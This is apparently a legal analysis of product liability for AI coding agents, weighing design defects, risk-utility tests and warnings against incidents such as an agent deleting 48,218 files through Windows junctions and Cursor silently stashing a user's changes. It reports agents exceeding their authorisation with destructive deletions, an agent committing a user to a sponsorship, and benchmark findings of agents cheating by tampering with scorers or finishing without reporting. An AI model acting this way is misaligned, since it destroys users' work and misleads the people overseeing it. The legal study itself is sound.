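Jurors who have never used a coding agent need something to compare it with, and a competent human programmer is the obvious choice. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) draws on the law on contractors and employees to ask when an agent has departed from the job the user authorised. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Baude's agent similarly departed from its job by deleting when he had authorised renumbering.

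Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent checks constraints, is open about uncertainty, confirms steps with the user and keeps logs. The standard defines the developer's duty of care, so it fits negligence better than a test based on expectations. But a careful programmer would do the first three before deleting a client's files.

Judging an agent as if it were a person can be too lenient. In August, Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup, and replied "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. People make typos too, but a scaffold can check every path before it runs a command. Agents can also act much faster than people. If the account of the 48,000 files is accurate, the agent deleted them in 103 seconds, or about 466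 a second. A person deleting files one at a time would have had a chance to notice the mistake and stop.

Comparing an agent with other agents gives firmer numbers, because a tester can run the same task 1,000 times on each. Lull's experts made a similar comparison in *Barker* when they testified that no competing loader of similar height had outriggers, the extending arms that steady a crane. But industry comparisons have limited value under the consumer-expectations test. As *Soule* recounts, the court in the bus case said that the standard is what the general public expects, not what the industry does. If every agent on the market deleted the wrong folder once in 1,000 runs, comparing them would not show that any of them was defective. Industry comparisons are more useful for showing that a safer design was feasible.

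For deletions, comparing the agent with a competent person fits the consumer expectations test better. Users give agents instructions in plain language and can reasonably expect them to be understood roughly as a competent person would understand them. No one who asked an assistant to renumber some pages would expect to lose a syllabus. These expectations may change as people get used to agents. If wrong deletions become familiar, users will expect less of agents, and the test will give them weaker protection.

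## Design defects judged by risk and benefit

A professional developer who loses under the consumer-expectations test can still argue under the risk-utility test that the agent's maker left out a safer design that was worth its cost. The risk-utility test is the main way to prove a design defect in states that have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test. It is harder for the user to meet, because the user normally has to identify such a design and show that it would have prevented the loss.

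### What section 2(b) requires

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its "foreseeable risks of harm", and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. The alternative must have been practical when the maker distributed the product, so a safeguard invented after an agent was distributed does not make that agent defective.

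The plaintiff doesn't have to build the alternative design. Under the comments to section 2, a qualified expert can simply testify that the maker could have adopted it. With coding agents, it makes sense for the expert to build it anyway, because a simple confirmation prompt may take an afternoon to write and a working version settles most arguments about feasibility. The plaintiff's burden is lighter still in California. Under *Barker*, the forklift case, a plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

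Courts often weigh a loose list of factors. The best-known list, which John Wade published in 1973, includes the product's usefulness, the availability of a safer substitute, and the user's ability to avoid the danger by being careful. A formula close to Learned Hand's captures the core of the comparison. Let *C* be the added yearly cost of the safer design, including any time or convenience that users lose. Let *N* be the number of sessions a year, *p*₀ the chance of a damaging deletion in each session under the existing design, *p*₁ the chance under the safer design, and *L* the average loss. Leaving out the safer design is a defect when

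*C* < *N* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

The right-hand side is the expected loss that the safer design prevents. The formula compares two versions of the agent, so a maker can excuse a missing safeguard by pointing to the work the agent saves only if the safeguard would make the agent save less work.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A vendor's coding agent runs every command without asking. Customers run a million sessions a year, and the agent makes one damaging deletion per 100,000 sessions, or ten a year. Each deletion costs the user $50,000, so the expected loss is $500,000 a year.

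The vendor could add a prompt that appears only before irreversible commands. Suppose 120,000 sessions a year contain one such command, a user takes five seconds to read and answer the prompt, and users' time is worth $60 an hour. Each prompt costs about 8 cents, or $10,000 a year in total. If the prompts prevent 80% of the loss, they save $400,000. The test requires this design, and would still require it if the engineering work cost another $100,000 a year.

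The vendor could instead require users to approve every command. With 50 commands in each session, users would have to answer 50 million prompts, at a cost of about $4.2 million. Even if these prompts stopped every wrong deletion, they would save only $500,000, so leaving them out is not a defect.

A prompt before every command would be better than no prompt only if the average loss exceeded about $420,000. The cheaper prompt is also available, and it prevents eight of the ten deletions. Preventing the other two would cost users more than $4.1 million in extra time, or about $2.1 million per deletion. A jury may not like this reasoning when the person in front of it has lost business records that a prompt before every command would have saved. But the test includes the time of every user, including the great majority who never lose a file.

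### Users who approve without reading

The example assumes that people read the prompts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists "approval fatigue" and "automation bias" as the characteristic weaknesses of systems that rely on human approval. Approval fatigue is the habit of clicking "yes" after too many requests, and automation bias is the tendency to trust whatever the machine proposes.

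Suppose an unread prompt takes one second to dismiss. Users who see a prompt in only 12% of sessions might read half of the prompts, while users who see 50 prompts per session might read one in twenty.

| Design | Prompts that users read | Yearly cost in users' time | Yearly loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before irreversible commands | All | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Ask before irreversible commands | Half | $6,000 | $200,000 |
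| Ask before every command | All | $4.2 million | $500,000 at most |
| Ask before every command | One in twenty | $1 million | $25,000 at most |

The test still requires the selective prompt even if users read only half of the selective prompts they see. The constant prompts become cheaper but protect almost nobody. Asking about everything could itself make a vendor's design defective, because on these figures switching to the selective prompt would save users time worth $994,000 and prevent at least $175,000 more in losses.

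Users' failure to read prompts before clicking doesn't make the design reasonable, because the vendor can easily foresee that people will stop reading by the fiftieth prompt. The vendor can still argue that a particular user was at fault, which may reduce what that user recovers.

### Sandboxes, delays, credentials and backups

Several alternative designs don't depend on the user's attention. A sandbox, for example, can keep an agent out of unrelated folders, but the agent has to change the project it is working on, so it often has access to the files the user cares about most that day.

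Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, but according to gentic.news, users still had to turn it on themselves the following spring. A vendor that already ships a safeguard can hardly call it impractical, so the dispute would be over whether it should be on by default. The vendor could cite *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a case about a school bus sold without an optional reversing alarm. New York's highest court held that a product isn't defective for lacking an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product well, knows about the option, and can weigh the risks of its own use. A software company with a security team meets those conditions, but a beginner who has never heard of a sandbox does not.

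Default settings can also increase risk. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user partly blames the wiping of a hard drive on the default settings of Google's coding agent Antigravity. The user says those settings let the agent run commands automatically. This is one user's account, but the default settings are easy to check.

Delayed deletion moves files to a holding area and erases them after a set period, such as 30 days. It uses extra storage and is unsuitable for data that the user must erase immediately, such as a leaked password. Hosts can also delay the deletion of databases, and Railway changed its deletion interface after the PocketOS loss. A plaintiff in federal court can't use a defendant's later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the defendant disputes its feasibility.

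Narrow credentials let an agent read a live database without being able to erase it. They are probably the best protection for remote data, but they don't protect files on a laptop. They also take some setting up and interrupt work whenever a job needs more access.

Automatic backups make a copy before the agent starts. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or the agent may delete it along with the original. The developer Owen Fox, in a guide summarised by gentic.news, recommends a related precaution, a worktree, which is a separate working copy of the project. He also recommends rules that block certain commands outright, and hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work.

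Each of these safeguards has to be worth its cost given the others, so a plaintiff can't simply list them all and ask why the vendor left any out. In the invented example, the selective prompt leaves $100,000 of expected loss when users read it. If delayed deletion costs $20,000 a year and prevents 90% of that loss, it saves $90,000 and the test requires it too. That leaves only $10,000, so a third safeguard that costs more than $10,000 a year fails the test. The 90% figure is generous, because a deletion that gets past one safeguard may well get past another.

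Some experimental evidence indicates that changes outside the model can make an agent safer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that judges the result. According to the conference version, simple hardening of the test environment cut the rate of such exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. The experiment concerned cheating, not lost files, but it supports the general claim that a maker can improve safety without retraining the model or making the agent less useful.

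### Whether a better-trained model counts

When no safeguard in the scaffold would have stopped a bad decision, the plaintiff may have to argue that the alternative design was a better model. The plaintiff would have to specify the change in training, since a general call for better training is not a design, and show that the change was feasible at the time. They would also have to estimate how much it would have cost and how it would have affected the model's usefulness. For example, a model that refuses to delete anything is very safe but bad at reorganising a project. Few plaintiffs could afford to train a competing model to prove the point.

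A plaintiff can much more easily point to a model that already existed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vendor's model makes 10 damaging deletions per million sessions and another model makes 2. Over a million sessions the better model prevents $400,000 of loss, so the test requires using it if the added cost is less than 40 cents per session. This argument suits a claim against a tool maker, which can often switch models by changing a setting. Against a company that trains its own models, the plaintiff could point to a safer model the company was already selling. The company would reply that the safer model is a different product at a different price, and that the law doesn't require every car to have the features of the most expensive one.

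Sometimes the scaffold chooses the model. After a developer lost a 700 GB home directory in August, Tom's Hardware reported that an automatic safety mechanism had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that this may have contributed to the loss. If so, the plaintiff could propose a modest alternative design that stops and asks the user before continuing with a different model. Keeping the newer model would be harder to defend as the safer design, because the switch was a safety measure.

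Published test results could help a plaintiff compare models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan, which produces the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published figures on how often agents running on 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two of Google's November models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's models, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two worst models.

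Differences that large are hard to dismiss as chance, and they suggest that lower rates were achievable. One test case also resembles the kind of harm that coding agents cause. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

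But the figures measure cheating, such as tampering with a scorer or crossing a forbidden boundary, not honest mistakes. A model that never cheats can still misread a path and erase a home directory. The figures also give a trivial shortcut the same weight as a ruinous one, and they describe models rather than a vendor's finished product with its own permission rules.

A plaintiff also cannot use 4.1% as *p*₀ in the formula, because the testers chose the scenarios and real sessions may rarely offer the same temptations. On Thaman's benchmark, models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they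 stay out of training data, but a defendant will demand to see them before a jury hears the results.

Reports from real use have a different weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An automated classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody outside the vendors knows how many sessions went well, so the collection can't be used to calculate an accident rate. It does help show that vendors could foresee destructive actions. A plaintiff should ask for the session counts in the vendors' records.

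### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer gave a detailed account on Reddit of how Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files despite an instruction to change only copies. The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, and ten of eleven repair jobs went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last job was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy of the project that the agent used for testing.

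Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The new script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the old mirror.

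The script also damaged the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions that programmers normally use to undo mistakes. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer admitted having no current copy elsewhere.

Almost all of this comes from the developer's own account, including the instructions, the counts, the cause and the lack of a remote copy. The many news stories don't corroborate it, because they trace back to the same Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says has since been deleted. A court would want the script, its log and Anthropic's records of the session.

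If the account is accurate, the scaffold worked as written and the model wrote a bad script, so this was a model misjudgment. The selective prompt from the worked example might not have helped, because the scaffold would have received one command to run a script, not 55,550 deletions. A developer who read the prompt carefully would have seen a request to clean up the mirror, which was part of the job. Delayed deletion has a similar problem, since a script can erase files directly without using the scaffold's deletion tool.

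A sandbox that let the agent write only to the mirror would have been much more effective, provided it checked where each junction really led. The agent needed to read the live project, not change it. Anthropic offers a sandbox, but Antipov points out that the built-in version doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. The developer could argue that Anthropic had shown the design was feasible on other systems but sold the agent to Windows users without it. Anthropic could reply that Windows would need different engineering, and the jury would have to estimate the cost.

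A snapshot taken before the agent started would also have saved the files, if it was stored outside the project. Windows has a built-in snapshot feature, but using it normally requires administrator rights. The easiest proposal to implement would be a line in the system prompt warning the model about junctions. Its value is doubtful, since the agent had reportedly already been told to leave the originals alone.

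Anthropic would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Junctions are a documented Windows feature, and people had already reported agents deleting the wrong folders. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a loss of about 240 GB after the user had mapped personal folders to another drive. The post is unverified and concerns another company's agent, but a careful vendor would read complaints about competing products.

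On balance the developer has a respectable design claim based on the sandbox or the snapshot. Its main weaknesses are the evidence and the missing backup. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote copy, and a jury might agree with them when it divides the blame.

### Whether a misjudgment is a design choice

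A vendor could object that section 2(b) doesn't apply to misjudgments because there is no design to compare with an alternative. When an engineer puts a fuel tank behind the rear axle, a jury can examine that decision. But nobody at Anthropic decided that Claude Code should follow junctions into a live project. That behavior came from a model with billions of weights, and no engineer can point to the weight that caused it.

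Even if no one chose the agent's particular action, people decided what the model's output could do. They gave the model a tool for running commands, chose which commands needed approval, and shipped the product without a snapshot or with the sandbox off. Permitting irreversible actions is a design choice. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) supports this approach, proposing that courts look through an AI system's conduct to the human choices that shaped it and treat the system's "safety architecture" as a proxy for the standard of care. This framework for handling evidence is not existing law, but courts can reach the same result under section 2(b) without it. Similarly, a jury can ask whether a car should have had a better seat belt even if the crash happened because the driver fell asleep.

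The reply convincingly shows that there is a design choice to examine, but not that the choice was unreasonable. An agent that could do nothing irreversible couldn't send an email or release an update, so the plaintiff still has to weigh the harm a restriction would prevent against the usefulness it would remove. The reply is also stronger for some misjudgments than for others. A safeguard can catch a command that erases a folder, but it is much less likely to catch a subtle error in new code that corrupts one customer record a day for six months, because each step looks like ordinary work. For that kind of harm, the plaintiff may have only the better-model argument.

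### How many failures are acceptable

No safeguard in the worked example eliminates the loss. Even with both the selective prompt and delayed deletion, and with users who read the prompts, the agent permanently destroys a user's files about once every five years. Under the test, that agent is reasonably safe, and the user bears the loss.

A court has to decide whether it is judging one bad run or the system's average performance. If any harmful deletion proved a defect, makers would in effect insure their users against such losses. Section 2(b) fits average performance better, because every copy shares the design and comparing designs depends on probabilities. Deleting the plaintiff's database doesn't by itself make the vendor's agent defective, but the agent may be defective if it deletes databases more often than a sensibly designed agent would.

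An agent might make fewer mistakes on average than a human programmer and still do more damage, because its mistakes are larger and happen faster. One deletion of 48,218 files, for example, can do more harm than many minor errors. The acceptable error rate should therefore depend on the expected loss as well as the number of errors.

Economists who study liability usually ask which side can reduce the risk more cheaply. Vendors control testing, defaults and the interface, while users decide which tasks to hand over and whether to keep a backup. If both can prevent harm, there is a good case for not holding vendors liable for some failures, since users who are sure of full compensation have less reason to back up their data. The case is weaker when users can't judge the danger. Most buyers don't know how often an agent destroys data, so they can't make sensible decisions about how much to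 use it or what precautions to take. A vendor that is liable only for unreasonable designs also doesn't need to include the remaining losses in its price.

Under Section 2(b), the user also normally recovers nothing if no safer design was feasible, however high the failure rate. The comments allow for an exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell them, but a coding agent that millions of people find useful won't qualify.

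Vendors also have an incentive not to measure how often their agents make wrong deletions, because the results would give plaintiffs evidence they need, and without them a vendor can claim that nobody knows the risk. The comments to section 2 reduce this incentive by holding makers responsible for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed. A court that follows them should ask a vendor with no figures why it didn't measure the rate.

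## Failure to warn and undisclosed background processes

A user who can't identify a safer design can still argue that the vendor should have warned users about the danger. Failure to warn is the third category of defect. It often doesn't fit background processes that users didn't know about, because the vendor didn't know about the process either, or because the process did no damage that product law covers.

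### Which risks need a warning

Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third), which CALI reprints, covers foreseeable risks of harm that "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced or avoided. A warning describes a danger, such as an agent's ability to permanently erase files. An instruction explains how to avoid the danger, for example by keeping a copy where the agent can't reach it.

Because the standard is close to negligence, a vendor doesn't have to mention a danger that it could not reasonably have foreseen.

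Under New Jersey's statute, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, an adequate warning is one that a reasonably prudent person would have given, with adequate information about the product's dangers and safe use. It must also take into account what the intended users ordinarily know. By that definition, "AI can make mistakes" is a poor warning for an agent that can delete files, because it doesn't mention that files could be lost or how to prevent it. The duty to warn can also apply to companies other than the agent's maker, such as a host that doesn't properly explain what an access token can delete, as seems to have happened at PocketOS.

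Warnings cost almost nothing to add, so leaving one out can look careless even if it would have prevented only a few injuries, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out. But users who see too many warnings stop reading them, just as they stop reading approval prompts. The Restatement's lead drafters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, later proposed that plaintiffs should have to identify a "reasonable alternative warning", as they have to identify a reasonable alternative design. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, found the idea persuasive. The requirement would suit coding agents well because the plaintiff would have to write out the missing warning and say which screen it belonged on, and the jury could judge whether anyone would have read it.

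### Obvious dangers and expert users

Sellers don't have to warn about obvious or generally known dangers, such as a knife's sharp edge, because users would learn nothing new from the warning. A vendor would argue that everybody now knows agents sometimes delete files, but few users know about a specific danger such as a tool that follows links out of its own folder.

Many courts also excuse sellers from warning experts about the dangers of their own trade. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held that a maker of air-conditioning equipment did not have to warn technicians about a hazard they should have known from their training. A vendor could similarly expect professional developers to know that some commands destroy unsaved work.

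This exception is much weaker for undisclosed background processes, because even a programmer with twenty years of experience can't know from that experience that a particular company's software deletes old copies at midnight.

### A warning is no substitute for a safer design

In Compliance Magazine describes the two duties as cumulative. The maker must design the product to eliminate or minimise the risks of foreseeable use, and must also warn about risks. Under the comments to section 2, if a maker can reasonably design a danger out, it can't leave most of the danger in place and rely on a warning instead. People miss, forget or misread warnings, and a single lapse can be enough for them to lose a database.

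In the invented example from the risk-utility test, wrong deletions cost users $500,000 a year, and a $10,000 confirmation prompt would prevent 80% of that loss. Suppose the vendor instead adds a warning to the manual that prevents 5% of the loss. Users would still lose $475,000 a year, and the prompt would prevent $380,000 of that. The design is therefore still defective, however clearly the vendor wrote the warning.

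Warnings are most useful for the risks that remain after the maker has added every safeguard worth its cost. A user who knows about those risks can keep a backup or decide not to give an agent access to a folder of family photographs.

### Warnings after the sale

Sometimes a maker learns of a danger only after customers have the product. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) makes a seller liable for not warning them if a reasonable person in its position would have done so. According to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), there are four conditions:

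- The seller knows that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the users, who would otherwise be unaware of the risk.
- A warning can reach them effectively.
- The burden of warning them does not outweigh the risk.

Many states recognise some version of this duty. Where state courts haven't ruled on it, a federal judge may have to predict what they would do. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire held that a lack of state precedent did not necessarily rule out such a claim. Minnesota limits the duty to special cases. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law* (Steenson, 1998) gives the example of Goodyear, which had to warn about a discontinued wheel rim because it kept selling tyres that fitted the rim.

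Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, quotes Henderson and Twerski calling the duty to warn after a sale a "monster duty". Manufacturers have good reason to fear it, since a machine can stay in use for 50 years and change hands five times. A manufacturer doesn't normally have to track down past buyers just because someone has invented a better safety device.

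The duty is much easier to meet with coding agents, because the vendor usually has an account for each user and can show a message the next time the program starts. Anthropic's *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026) is a modest example of a useful notice. On 8 March, when clocks went forward, the app froze for some people with scheduled tasks because it searched endlessly for tasks in the skipped hour. The notice gave the cause, the version to install and a workaround, which was to switch temporarily to a time zone without daylight saving. But it was on a status page, which reaches only people who think to look there. If a fault were deleting files, a careful vendor would put the notice in the program.

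Because vendors can easily reach their users, most disputes under section 10 would be about when the vendor knew of the danger and whether the risk was substantial.

### Software that changes every week

If every update is a new distribution, section 2(c) applies again to each one, based on what the vendor could have foreseen on that date. If the only sale was the original subscription, risks discovered later fall under section 10, and the customer must prove a substantial risk. The first reading is more natural for an update that installs a new copy of the program on the user's laptop, but less certain for a change the vendor makes on its own servers.

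Updates can come much faster than once a week. Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code spanned April to late June. That is 106 version numbers, or more than one a day if Anthropic skipped none. Users can't be expected to read that many release notes, so a warning hidden in one of them is probably inadequate.

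Most updates need no warning. A vendor should separately announce changes that affect safety, such as wider permissions or a new routine that deletes files. A changed default may also belong in the announcement, although the lower default reasoning effort that Anthropic set in March 2026 mainly affected the quality of answers. The most dangerous updates remove a safeguard, because a user who has relied on a confirmation prompt for a year will assume that the prompt will still appear.

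Fast updates also help the vendor, because a fix that reaches everyone may leave nothing to warn about. But a fix doesn't help people who have already lost work, and some of them could recover it if the vendor told them where to look.

### Four kinds of background process

Which defect category fits a background process depends mostly on whether the vendor intended it and whether it told users.

| Kind of process | Example | Defect category that fits best |
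|---|---|---|
| Documented | Usage data sent by default | Design defect, or failure to warn if the explanation is inadequate |
| Undocumented but intended | A nightly deletion of old copies that nobody mentioned | Failure to warn, and often design defect |
| Accidental | An internal routine that clears a user's changes | Manufacturing defect or design defect; failure to warn once the vendor knows or should know |
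| Set up by the user | A task that the user scheduled every ten minutes | Usually none, unless the instructions or safeguards were poor |

Documented background processes are common, and a user who could have read about one and disabled it has a weak failure-to-warn claim. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* reports on the traffic of seven coding agents, intercepted between July and September 2025. In one test run with default settings, Claude Code sent almost a thousand requests containing usage data, 2.4 MB in all. Two settings turned this off.

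Disclosure can still be inadequate, because vendors' manuals are long. A user can move a Claude Code session into the background, where it continues without an open terminal. Anthropic explains in its documentation that this can stop a command that is still running, and that the model then has no record of having started it and may run it again. Repeating a test is harmless, but repeating a billing script could charge customers twice. One sentence deep in a manual seems a poor warning of that risk, and an on-screen message would be easy to add. A design that gave the model a record of the interrupted command would be better still.

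Failure to warn best fits background processes that the vendor intended but did not document, because the vendor knew about them and the product matched its design. Some of these processes are harmless. Scientific American describes a feature of Claude Code that used simple word patterns to detect frustrated users. The feature came to light when the source code leaked in March 2026. It measured how the product was doing and did not change the model's answers. A routine that deletes old copies without telling the user is far more serious, and a user who lost the only good version of a project that way would have a strong claim.

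A vendor can't warn about an accidental process that it has no reason to suspect, so the user has to rely on a manufacturing or design claim, at least at first. The evidence for such a claim can be weak. In *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, a user complains that the editor rewrote about 100 files every five minutes with identical content, briefly leaving some of them empty, which crashed another program. The user's explanation of the cause came from Cursor's agent and may be wrong.

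Users set up the last kind themselves. Claude Code has a command, /loop, that repeats a request at intervals. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program confirms the interval, repeating tasks expire after seven days, and one setting disables the scheduler. The expiry limits the damage from a forgotten task. If a user types the command without a request, the agent follows a standard list of chores that includes tidying up code. It is supposed to delete things only to continue work that the user has already authorised. Breaking this rule would be a model misjudgment, and the user would have to argue that the design was defective.

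### Cursor clears a user's work

On 28 March 2026, about two and a half hours of work disappeared from the files of a developer using Cursor. The developer explains in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (Razumovskiy, 2026) that the agent was only reading files at the time, to find out why a chart had stopped appearing. Twenty-eight seconds into this task, something ran a Git command that moved unsaved changes in 45 files into a side store, called a stash, and returned the files to their last saved version. The agent carried on with the old files, and the model no longer had a record of the earlier changes because the scaffold had shortened the conversation.

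The developer found the stash and recovered the work. The logs are unusually good evidence. Cursor's own Git log showed changed files at 22:05:07 and no changes five seconds later, with no command in between that could explain it. The developer also tested whether shortening a long conversation triggered the problem, and found that it did not. (Cursor's agent collected most of this material, so the product helped to document its own failure.)

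A Cursor staff member replied that the editor's checkpoints are separate from Git, so they were not supposed to work this way. The staff member said this appeared to be a bug in which an internal operation ran destructive commands without asking, and called it "a known issue class" that the team was investigating. The thread ends without a fix.

This process was accidental and probably a scaffold bug. The reply would help the developer show that the software departed from its intended design, although a court might still treat a flaw in every copy as a design defect. A plaintiff could also easily propose an alternative design with a confirmation step before any internal command that clears a user's changes.

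The words "known issue class" matter most for a warning claim. If Cursor knew of similar cases before it released version 2.6.21, which this developer was using, section 2(c) may have required a warning with that release. If it learned of them later, section 10 applies. In either case, a useful warning would have been to save work to Git often and to look in the stash if changes disappeared. A plaintiff would ask Cursor for the earlier reports and their dates.

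The claim would be worth little because the developer recovered the files. But another user might never think to look in the stash, and Git eventually discards stored changes that nothing refers to.

### A report that its author withdrew

A second report appeared the next day. *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026) linked to a complaint that the agent was resetting a project to the version on the server every ten minutes, destroying all unsaved changes. The complaint included timings and monitoring results. A commenter on Hacker News investigated and replied that Claude Code had no code that would run this command, and guessed that the user had scheduled the reset with /loop and forgotten about it.

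That guess was wrong too. The person who complained eventually traced the resets to a tool they had built and left running for testing. When its settings pointed to a local folder, the tool reset that folder each time it checked for changes.

The user had set up this process, and Anthropic's product had no defect. Yet the mistake was easy to make. Resets at exact ten-minute intervals suggest a timer but don't identify the program running it. The author had checked for Git processes every tenth of a second and found none, but another commenter noted that a Git command can finish faster than that. A log of every Git command and what had started it would have been better evidence.

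The false version spread quickly. On 30 March, Bob (2026) repeated it as fact in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* and blamed an "undisclosed background behavior". Plaintiffs who use public complaints to show that a vendor knew about a danger should check how those complaints were resolved. A user who relies on the malfunction theory must also rule out other causes, including any scripts left running on the developer's computer.

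### The hidden marker in Claude Code

On 30 June 2026, an independent developer published *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026), an analysis of a hidden signal in Claude Code. The analysis found the signal in the sentence of the system prompt that gives the model the date. The scaffold could replace the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three near-identical characters, and could also write the date with slashes instead of hyphens. Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, enough to encode the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the user was connecting through an address on a hidden list, whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab, and whether the computer was set to one of two Chinese time zones.

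The check ran only for people who had set Claude Code to connect to an address other than Anthropic's, such as that of a reseller or a service that chooses between models. Thereallo's computer was unaffected.

Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer said the company launched the marker in March. It was meant to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic removed the code. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that China's National Vulnerability Database called the marker a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. That description is somewhat stronger than the published code supports, because the marker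 recorded a time zone and a type of connection, not a precise location. However, the same part of the prompt could also include the user's email address.

The marker was an undocumented but intended process, so failure to warn seems to fit. But product law covers harm to people and property, and changing an apostrophe harms neither. Section 9 of the Restatement (Third), on sellers' misrepresentations, has the same limit. A trespass claim would be no easier, because in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the Supreme Court of California rejected one over unwanted emails that neither damaged nor impaired a computer system.

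Privacy law fits the real complaint better, which is that the software reported on its users without notifying them. But a claim for intrusion usually requires conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and a court might not find that reporting a time zone setting meets that standard.

Deception law fits better still. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that hide facts important to customers, and many states let customers sue under similar laws. Customers who sue under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, so they would have to argue that they would have refused the tool or paid less for it if they had known. The best claimant would be an authorised customer who used one of the listed services for a legitimate reason. Users in China would have a harder time because Anthropic, according to Chow, replied that they were never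 supposed to be using Claude Code.

Anthropic could say that disclosure would have helped resellers avoid detection. Thereallo argues that serious resellers could evade the marker anyway by changing an address or a time zone, so it mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual setups. Anthropic could also have announced that it checked for resale without explaining how. That would have given honest users the information they cared about and told resellers little they couldn't guess.

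### Whether a warning would have changed anything

A missing warning causes harm only if the user would have acted differently had they read one. This is hard to prove because the plaintiff has to describe a decision they never made, and they have an obvious reason to describe it in a way that helps their case.

Many courts help plaintiffs prove causation by applying the heeding presumption, which assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the seller shows otherwise. Geistfeld defended this approach in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* while the Restatement (Third) was still a draft. Most courts presumed causation at the time, but the draft required plaintiffs to prove it. He argued that without the presumption, sellers would have too little incentive to warn about risks they can't remove. Critics reply that no study has shown that the presumption leads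 to better warnings or fewer injuries. Geistfeld's argument seems stronger for coding agents than for most products, because users can reduce the remaining risk of a wrong deletion themselves by keeping a backup.

The Cursor developer has better evidence than a presumption. The project's Git history shows no saved versions between the morning, when the developer copied the project, and the reset just after 10 p.m., but it shows eight in the roughly seven hours after the reset. The developer also wrote a rule telling the agent to stop work whenever it found a stash. Cursor could answer that losing work changes a programmer's habits more than any notice could, and that every programmer already knows to save often. But a notice that the editor itself might clear unsaved changes would have given this developer a new and specific reason to save often.

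In the withdrawn case, no warning from Anthropic could have helped, because the author's own tool, not Claude Code, reset the files.

There is strong evidence that users would have acted differently had they known about the marker, but a product claim would still need a damaged file or an injured person. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that within days of the discovery, the Chinese technology company told its employees to stop using Claude Code at work from 10 July. (Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the story.) If Alibaba gave up the tool on learning about the marker, it would probably never have adopted the tool had it known. That helps to show that the marker was important to users, which a deception claim requires.

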